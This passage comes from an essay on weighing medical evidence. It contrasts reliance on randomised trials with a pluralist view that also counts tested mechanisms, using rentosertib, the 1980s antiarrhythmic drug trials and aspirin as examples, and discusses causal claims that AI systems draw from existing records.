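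Rentosertib shows how the two views differ. The drug's benefit is unproven if we consider only its small trial. A pluralist would also count the laboratory evidence that blocking TNIK reduces scarring, and that the developers chose this target before they knew how patients would respond. The pluralist could reasonably be more confident than the trial alone allows, while still waiting for the larger trial to repeat the result.

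People may give too much weight to a plausible mechanism. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. A randomised trial then found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. Language models increase this risk because they can produce a convincing mechanism for almost any result. Eulig's agents, for example, gave a convincing but wrong explanation for a correct measurement.

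Pluralists can answer that a mechanism counts as evidence only when someone has tested it, and that medicine has sometimes established a benefit without knowing the details of the mechanism. Doctors used aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it acts. Some pluralists accept such cases because there was good evidence that some mechanism existed. On that reading, a large, well-run trial can supply much of both kinds of evidence by itself, and the two views will usually agree about such a trial.

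They disagree more about claims that an AI system draws from existing records. Someone who accepted the fourth step of the argument could trust such a claim once it had a defensible graph, a suitable estimate and a reassuring sensitivity analysis. A pluralist would also ask whether anyone had tested the mechanism, whether other data gave the same result, and whether the claim had predicted anything new. These questions are reasonable because the graph is based on someone's knowledge of mechanisms and earlier experiments. If that knowledge is wrong, even a careful analysis based on the graph will be wrong.
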